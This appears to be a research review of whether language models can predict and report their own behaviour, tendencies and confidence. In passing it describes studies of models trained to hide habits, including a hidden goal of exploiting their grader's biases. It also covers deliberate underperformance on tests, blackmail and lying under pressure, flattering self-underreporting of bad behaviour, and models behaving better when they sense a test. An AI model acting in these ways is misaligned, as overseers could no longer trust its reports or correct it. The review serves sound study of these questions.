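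Claude can also make the opposite error and overestimate the effect of an instruction. Another prompt asked it how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude ignored that instruction in all five samples and answered 1 hour, which was correct. Yet it predicted that removing the instruction would change its answer more than removing any other part of the prompt. Removing the requirement to answer in hours had the largest effect, because Claude then usually answered 60.

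#### The ranking of 18 models

More capable models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147, but Qwen3-8B scored 0.108, well above the much larger Llama-3.3-70B at 0.056. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below zero.

The researchers describe these scores as far from the ceiling of 1, but the ceiling is 1 only for the two tasks with text answers, where the dummy scores zero. Skill can't exceed 1 minus the dummy's score, so if the dummy scores 0.85, even perfect predictions have a skill of only 0.15. Zeng and colleagues note that the two text tasks contribute much of the average. These tasks may also need the least self-knowledge, because a model can predict its answer to a maths problem by solving it, and can change the answer by editing one of the numbers.

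The ranking of the models is also uncertain. It is based on only one sample of each model's behaviour per prompt. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but Anthropic's models and OpenAI's reasoning models ran at 1. Those models therefore behaved more randomly, and even perfect self-knowledge would not have let them predict the random part.

#### What training improves

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for accurate predictions about themselves. The training questions came from about 100 datasets, none of which appeared in the test. Average skill rose for all three models, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. When the models were trained only on longer conversations involving tools, two improved on the benchmark but Qwen3-8B got worse.

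They then had models predict each other's behaviour. If the training had taught Llama to draw on its own internal workings, Llama should have predicted its own behaviour best. Instead, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The results are mixed, though, because Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on one task. Overall, a model's general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

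In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found the same with more natural examples. They searched real conversations for odd behaviour and tested which edits to the prompt made it stop. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of the program's variables were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

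Training on thousands of such cases made models much better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of conversation the training had not covered. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation and the proposed edit, also did about as well as the trained models.

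These results do not contradict *Looking Inward*, whose questions were mostly about short answers that a model could compute on the spot. To predict the effect of an edit, a model has to compare two possible responses, often long ones. A good general theory of how models behave may be more useful for this than a partial simulation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

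### Using a fresh copy

A model's earlier output can also make its prediction wrong. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, always in a new conversation. The answer was the octopus 37 times out of 40.

In 12 other conversations, Schwitzgebel first asked the models for their second-favourite animal. They chose the octopus 11 times, and then usually named a crow or another member of the crow family as their favourite. In ten of these conversations, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if asked for its favourite first, and it always answered no or probably not. Grok and ChatGPT put the chance of ever naming the octopus as their favourite at or near zero.

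One could argue that "you" refers only to the character in that conversation, who really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that an accurate model could then have said that a different first question would have produced a character who liked octopuses best. The test is small, but the error is large. It is also easy to understand, because once a model has written that crows are its favourite, the most consistent continuation is that they always were.

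Christian and Mazor measured the same kind of interference in decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 65 scenarios, with and without the person's race and gender. When asked to decide as they would have without knowing these facts, the models gave answers that were further from the decisions they had made without the information. The average difference in log-odds rose from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1. For scale, a shift of 1.34 turns an even chance into about 79%. Showing the models a version of the scenario without race and gender didn't solve the problem while the original was still in the conversation.

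A program can run the model to get an answer that the model cannot predict. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy never receives the person's race or gender, so it doesn't have to simulate a decision made without them. When the models received the copy's decision, they usually adopted it, and their answers came closer to the ones they gave without that information than under any other method.

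The models did not always use the tool, however. When told to decide as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 called a copy of itself in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Qwen also sometimes left the race or gender in the prompt it sent to the copy.

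## Describing its own tendencies

When a user insists that an assistant's correct answer is wrong, the assistant sometimes gives in. Whether it gives in to one particular message is a single answer. How often it gives in is a tendency, which takes many messages to measure. If s₁, …, s_N are the situations that count, and p_θ(a | sᵢ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation sᵢ, the tendency is the average

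(1/N) Σᵢ p_θ(a | sᵢ).

A model may be able to work out one short answer while predicting it, but it can't work out its average rate of a behavior this way. The average covers situations that aren't in the prompt, and no single forward pass computes it. Similarly, a loaded die has a definite chance of landing on six, but the number isn't written on the die. To state its own rate correctly, a model must have learned it or infer it from something present in the forward pass.

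### Naming a habit learned from examples

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models can sometimes describe a behaviour they have just learned. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. One model learned to always choose the riskier of two options from examples that did not label that option as risky. According to Lindsey, when asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Another model learned to write programs with security holes, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of how such a model can describe itself.

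Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. After ordinary fine-tuning, 100% of the answers about risk and 82% of those about code matched the trained habit. A third habit, playing a game in which the model steers another person into saying a secret word, was harder to report. The model's answers revealed the word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

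A model might call its code insecure after almost any odd training, so these scores need a control. Bozoukov and colleagues reduced each habit to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activations. Adding a habit's vector was enough to produce the matching self-description. When they used the vector from the risk training and asked about code, only about 20% of answers called the code insecure. When they used the code vector and asked about risk, about 10% reported the risk habit, so the descriptions were specific to the habit.

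Models can also report changes that their training examples did not show. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then realigned them with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves, for instance as good or evil. Across 15 model versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79.

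Some of that agreement is to be expected, because calling itself evil is also the sort of thing a misaligned model writes. The models that went through the second round of training are a harder test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not directly comparable, since the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. But self-ratings improved for all three models, while only the full-sized model's harmfulness returned almost to its original level.

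### Adapters that make models report

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports more reliable. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B in most experiments, to give each a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make any copy describe its own habit. As in the quantization experiment, every model gets the same added weights, so a correct report about a new habit has to draw on the weights of the model that has it.

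The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess these habits. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the habit 59% of the time using the adapter and 53% using the next-best tool. Another model had 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers. The model revealed 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but the adapter never brought out the goal.

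The adapter also produces many false reports, because models using it tend to report habits from its training set that they don't have. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described roughly that behavior in 33.0% of responses, but models without the habit also did so in 15.8%. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out information the model already represents, since even one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

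An implanted habit is relatively easy for a model to describe because somebody chose it and trained the model on many examples of it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than the original in 13 categories of harmful request. When the models had to identify these changes without an adapter, they did worse than random guessing on most measures. The researchers' new adapter receives the effect of the fine-tuning as a separate input. On models and categories outside its training, it gave the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier) 56.3% of the time for versions of Qwen3-14B, compared with 48.4% for always giving the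 most common label. For Gemma-3-12B, the adapter was barely better than always giving the most common label (51.9% against 51.0%).

A classifier trained on the models' activations often did about as well as the adapters, so here too the activations contain information that the models do not report without help.

### Does the description fit this model in particular?

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, tests whether models can predict their ordinary habits, rather than ones implanted for an experiment. Six of its nine evaluations cover accuracy on exam questions, giving in to pushback, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias, lying under pressure, and misusing tools under pressure. Another tests whether an agent resorts to blackmail or similar conduct when its goals are threatened. The other two use a simulated airline help desk to measure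 how often the model breaks company rules and how often it passes the customer to a human.

Six of the 12 model entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each. In the pushback test, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user insists on another. A prediction method estimates every rate, and its score is the correlation r between the estimates and the measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. In the pushback test, the score shows how well a model can predict which subjects it gives in on most often. Estimates that are all too high or too low by the same amount don't lower the score,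 but a model that gives the same estimate for every condition scores 0.

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 methods, of which these are the most informative:

| Information | Source of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
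| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average | +0.53 |

Self-reports were almost useless when models were given only a description. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Such predictions could fail because they are based on different situations from those in the test, so the researchers also showed models the exact items. The correlation rose to +0.24, which by itself would suggest modest self-knowledge.

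The control question used the same items but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. It scored +0.28, slightly higher than the question about "you", but the interval for the difference includes zero. Asking about "you" therefore added no detectable accuracy, and the result doesn't show that models know AI in general better than they know themselves.

The +0.35 correlation for other models' predictions partly reflects averaging, which cancels some of the errors in individual predictions. A fairer test compares one model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of each model in turn. These predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The small gap suggests that the predictions contained little knowledge specific to the model that made them.

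A model's track record helped both the model itself and other models predict its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's past rates than the model itself did. This could be because Claude is a better forecaster, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read each other's records. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's (+0.24 against +0.25).

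None of this would matter if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. To estimate how much there is, let c be the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, and r_pool the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is then about

1 − (r_pool / c)².

With c = 0.9 and r_pool = 0.6, for example, the share is 0.56. For exam accuracy, it was only about 0.04 because the same subjects are hard for almost every model, so poor self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules, it was about 0.97, so models had much more to know about themselves, yet their self-predictions from the test items scored only +0.11.

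### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did change the rates they gave. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they had the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves.

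One reason may be that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and a question about AI agents with an estimate. When only the subject of the question changed, the proportion of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%.

The lower estimate is sometimes the more accurate one. When models estimated how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points, their estimates were too low by only 0.02 on average, while their estimates for AI agents were too high by 0.31. Across all the evaluations, the typical error was nearly the same for both questions (0.25 and 0.27). Asking about AI agents removes much of the bias towards underestimating bad behavior, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate.

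### How firm the negative result is

Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims and methods before scoring the final test data. Nine of 13 expected results held, one held partly and three failed. One failure concerned model size. Frontier models' self-reports were better than smaller models' by 0.02, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a useful improvement is still possible. The airline scores are also uncertain because they rest on only seven conditions per model.

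In the tests of agents, the model saw only the opening of a long interaction, so a wrong prediction could reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest. Two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did nothing harmful in any condition of the blackmail test. The researchers had to leave them out because a correlation can't be calculated without variation in behaviour, even if a model correctly predicts that it would never blackmail anyone. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved better than they would in real use.

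### Training a model on its own record

If a model cannot accurately report how often it behaves in a certain way, a developer could measure the rate and train the model to report it. But this training can also change the behaviour. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 of 100 questions, and the developer trains it to report 60. If the training also makes the model more agreeable, it may now answer yes to 70, so its report of 60 would be wrong. The developer can go back to the original model, train it to report 70 and measure again, repeating the process until the number in the training data matches the behaviour of the model trained on it, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

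Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this with four open models. They asked each model to predict its own bias towards saying yes, and compared the predictions with its behaviour before and after training. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, and its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well (correlations of 0.94 and 0.95). Qwen2.5-72B changed more, and its predictions fitted the old behaviour better than the new (0.95 against 0.85), so it was still partly describing its old behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B changed most. The researchers say that it also partly describes its old behaviour, but according to the labels on their results, its predictions fitted the new behaviour better (0.93 against 0.74).

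The training did not produce general self-knowledge. It improved results on some evaluations but not others, and the gains differed between models. The researchers also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, in which a model learns to predict properties of single answers. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported tendencies only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a property of one answer is already in the activations, so training only has to connect it to the output. On this account, a rate over many situations isn't present in any single forward pass, so the model has to memorise it.

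### A new trait and an old habit

This explanation seems to rule out what Betley and colleagues found, since being risk-seeking is also a tendency. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. The training added nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text, even for a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For the model that chose safely, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a fixed vector without any other fine-tuning also made the model describe itself correctly.

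Unlike an ordinary rate, this trait is present in every forward pass, including the one that answers a question about risk. The vector that makes the model choose the gamble also makes it write "risk-seeking". The report is correct because of the internal change it describes, which is enough for the looser definitions of introspection. However, the model need not have observed any of its choices. Lindsey sees an introspective mechanism in this, but Bozoukov and colleagues are more doubtful. They found that the vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and suggest that the model may be adopting a separate persona for each subject.

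If a constant vector explains the success, models should be worse at reporting habits that depend on circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned the behaviour almost perfectly but could not report that it had a trigger, although Betley and colleagues had more success with this test. Most of *Strangers to Themselves* also concerns behaviour that varies with circumstances. Which subjects a model gives in on most is a much harder question than whether it tends to take risks.

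How often a model describes a habit also depends on when it acquired the habit. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues gave a model a hidden habit either before or after they trained the adapter. With the adapter attached, models described the two habits tested in 22% and 26% of responses when the habit was added after that training, but in only 8% and 10% when it was added before. General knowledge of AI assistants also helps less with an unusual new trait.

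How a model describes its ordinary risk-taking and how it behaves seem to depend on different parts of its internal state. In people, for example, more self-control goes with taking fewer risks. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that such links were weak or absent between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to four small open models while the models filled in questionnaires or played two gambling games, and compared the effects with those of random vectors.

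Vectors made from descriptions of personality shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not shift play in any of 40. Vectors made from a model's choices in a game shifted its play in all 16 tests but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. The choice-based vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they probably represented how to play one game more than a general preference for risk. Combining vectors could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it played more riskily. The direction found by fine-tuning in Wang's experiment affected both choices and self-description, but a model's everyday choices need not depend on such a direction.

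### Ignorance or suppression

Models might know their tendencies but have learned in training not to admit them. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, makes a related argument from 4,595 conversations with 115 models. When a model began a conversation by denying that it had preferences, it later denied having experiences 52–63% of the time, compared with 10–16% in other conversations. DeTure attributes the denials to training and argues that a model taught to misrepresent itself on one subject can't be trusted on others. But the study concerns preferences and experience, not rates of behaviour, so no measured rate could show that a denial is false.

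Training can suppress accurate reports. AuditBench deliberately trained models this way, and the adapter recovered some of the suppressed information. *Strangers to Themselves* also found signs of suppression in ordinary models. On the test of misusing tools, models predicted a rate of 0% for themselves and for any other model named in the question, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general. On the test of choosing wrong answers for points, a small Gemini model predicted an average rate of 75% when the question described the behaviour vaguely and 0% when it described the behaviour explicitly.

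The researchers therefore tried to avoid these denials by changing how they asked. In a list experiment, a method from opinion surveys, they asked the model only how many of several behaviours it would engage in. Comparing its answers for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of that behaviour's rate without the model having to admit to it. The estimates did not correlate with what the models did (0.00, interval −0.09 to +0.10). When the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, one model gave informative answers about misusing tools (+0.47), but the others tested did not.

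Suppression therefore explains some of the zeros, but the answers that were not suppressed mostly fitted AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They suggest using a linear probe to look for the unreported rates in an open model's activations.

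## Judging what it knows and can do

A model's accuracy is also a tendency, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right. A model that labels some answers "90% sure" and others "just guessing" is more useful than an equally accurate model that always sounds certain, as long as the labels match how often those answers are right.

### Ten answers at 80%

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and six are right. A calibrated model would get eight right on average, so this one looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. But ten answers are too few to be sure, since a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

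The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each right answer here adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is

(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28.

A lower score is better. If the model had stated 60% confidence each time, it would have scored 0.24. Even stating 50% each time would have scored 0.25. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c = p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

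A model that gives 60% confidence every time is calibrated here, but its confidence doesn't show which six answers to trust. A model that gives 90% for the six right answers and 65% for the four wrong ones still averages 80%, so it is as overconfident as before, but a user who accepts only answers above 70% will make no mistakes. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

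A developer who has measured a model's overconfidence can scale its confidence scores down, but scaling can't improve discrimination because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

### Probabilities and words

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence in answer C by the probability it gives to the token "C". They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates that number like any other text, and it cannot look up its token probabilities, which the final layer produces. Ackerman notes that earlier layers may still contain a signal that correlates with those probabilities.

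Ackerman traces research on calibration in language models back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. The paper compared token probabilities on multiple-choice tests with how often the answers were right. It also introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", to test whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly.

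Later research concentrated on the confidence that models state in words, partly because many companies do not release token probabilities. In its review of this work, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stated confidence is often too high but tends to improve with a model's capability. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities.

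### How well current models do

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning, while others ask for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses among four options and always gives 25% as its confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

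Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it got 55% of the questions right. Newer Claude models did better than older ones, with Opus improving from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions. Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy, since a model that is right more often can have a lower Brier score without being any better at judging what it knows.

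Calibration also depends on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six mostly newer models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 97.9% and 97.1% of its answers right. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best scores in ConfidenceBench, but on this test Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and got only 84.3% right. The test is small, with 34 questions in three versions each.

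High confidence is more informative in some other tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its error was only 0.008.

#### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. The AA-Omniscience test rewards this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counting refusals as zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

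These scores depend on both how much a model knows and how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and gave no definite answer to about 10%. When it didn't know the answer, it answered wrongly about twice as often as it held back. On AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite, training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer.

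In AwarenessBench's knowledge-boundary test, Li and colleagues had models answer difficult exam questions and then say whether they thought they knew how to solve them. A model scores a point for saying yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. This test and the test of recognising one's own writing together account for people's large lead over the median model on "self-awareness".

The scoring may exaggerate that lead. Someone who gets 5% of the questions right can score 95% by always saying no, whereas a model that gets half of them right scores 50% if it always gives the same reply. The questions come from GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard even for specialists, so many of the people probably knew the questions were too hard for them. That is self-knowledge, but it is easier than judging which questions one can answer when they are near the limit of one's ability.

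### Handing the question to a teammate

Ackerman's Delegate Game tests a model's confidence without asking the model to describe it. The model is given a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible as a team. Before the game, it is shown how the teammate did on similar questions. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Humble wording doesn't affect the score.

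Ackerman tested 17 models or modes of models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without reasoning, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The questions covered science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A separate test beforehand showed which questions each model could answer correctly.

A model could succeed by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things are related after removing what other variables explain. Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, its answer type or human-rated difficulty, its length and its share of non-letter characters. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

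Many models still showed a significant but weak correlation between answering a question correctly in the first test and choosing to answer it in the game, with partial correlations of at most 0.3. A model may track its uncertainty accurately and still answer incorrectly, so Ackerman also compared the choices with how widely the model had spread its token probabilities among the four options. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

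The models also misread signs of difficulty. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Some were generally biased towards answering or towards passing. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little, and that the pattern was much the same when the model could skip a question instead. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either the model or its teammate would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

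This is better evidence than a stated percentage, because the model has to use its confidence in an unfamiliar way. But it doesn't establish privileged access, because Ackerman did not control for whether other models got the same questions right. Some questions may be hard for language models even though they don't look hard to people.

### Knowing that no tool is needed

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, also has to decide when to rely on itself. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) separates this judgement from the behaviour that should follow it. In one condition, the model only lists the tools a task requires, while in the other it does the task and may call any tool.

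The score for each task is the number of tools in both the model's selection and the correct one, divided by the number in either. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. Only the weather requires a tool, so a model that also searches for the capital scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools, a single call reduces the score to 0.

| Tasks | GPT-5, knowing | GPT-5, acting | GPT-5.5, knowing | GPT-5.5, acting |
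|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step needs a tool | 96.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Some steps need a tool | 86.0% | 36.6% | 85.5% | 50.1% |
| No step needs a tool | 94.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 32.7% |

On 45% of the tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5.5 correctly stated in one condition that it needed none, but called one anyway in the other. The figure was 39% for GPT-5. A model's correct statement about what it needs therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior.

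An unnecessary call is not always a mistake, though. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the tasks that supposedly needed no tools, while GPT-5 completed 61% of them with fewer calls. The extra calls may have helped, or GPT-5.5 may simply be the better model. GPT-5 also produced the reference solutions for the benchmark, which could favour it.

Calling this self-awareness is also questionable because the researchers used general rules to decide which tools were necessary. For example, they assumed that a language model needs a tool for live data but not for translation. They did not test what each model could do unaided. A model could therefore get a perfect score for knowing when it needs a tool by using general facts about language models.

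### Forecasting success on longer tasks

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. The people were overconfident at first but adjusted their estimates afterwards. A version of Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

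Coding agents make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the jobs it saw. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures, began accepting only about half, and earned more, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

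The gap is very large on harder software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, then asked another agent running on the same model how likely the finished code was to be correct.

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
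| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The forecasts barely separated good code from bad, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Forecasts made before any code existed did slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success because it saw that the task depended on an obscure setting. After reading a plausible attempt, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the code failed.

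Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the forecasts for good and bad code about equally, so rescaling the forecasts worked better.

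*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Across five open models and three sets of questions, the confidence agents stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85, higher than any measure based on token probabilities in a single run. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so an early estimate might concern a plan they later dropped.

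The type of task may explain why final confidence worked here but not for code. A search agent that has found a person who matches every clue has strong evidence in its context, whereas a coding agent that has written a plausible fix may still have no evidence about the hidden tests used to grade it. If so, the search agents' good discrimination depends heavily on the transcript, which an outsider could also read.

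### How hard a question looks

A model can be well calibrated without access to its internal state. If it assigns 95% confidence to its answers on simple sums and 20% to those on obscure dates, and most models do well on the sums and badly on the dates, its estimates will be fairly accurate. Anyone who knows which questions are usually hard could give the same estimates.

Training can improve confidence in this way. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state its chance of success at every step of a task, and rewarded it according to the Brier score. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the model could recognise tasks that it tended to fail. It was much worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, where the task's difficulty is no help.

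Simple counts can predict better than a model's trained confidence. In recordings of a text adventure, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.722 for the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara removed what those two variables explained, the confidence signal still had an AUROC of 0.677, so the model had learned more from training than to track them.

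Like *Looking Inward*, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared a model's predictions about itself with a second model's. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's success on exam questions. When they could see the answers given, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success.

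This tie could hide some private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that three models of similar size had matching outcomes on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A model's signal about its own success would therefore usually predict another model's success too.

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, then compared the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. A probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over a probe on the other model's activations on factual questions, but no advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if the advantage comes from memory, because an outsider can see that a fact is obscure but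 not whether a particular model has stored it, while the difficulty of a calculation is easier to judge from the question.

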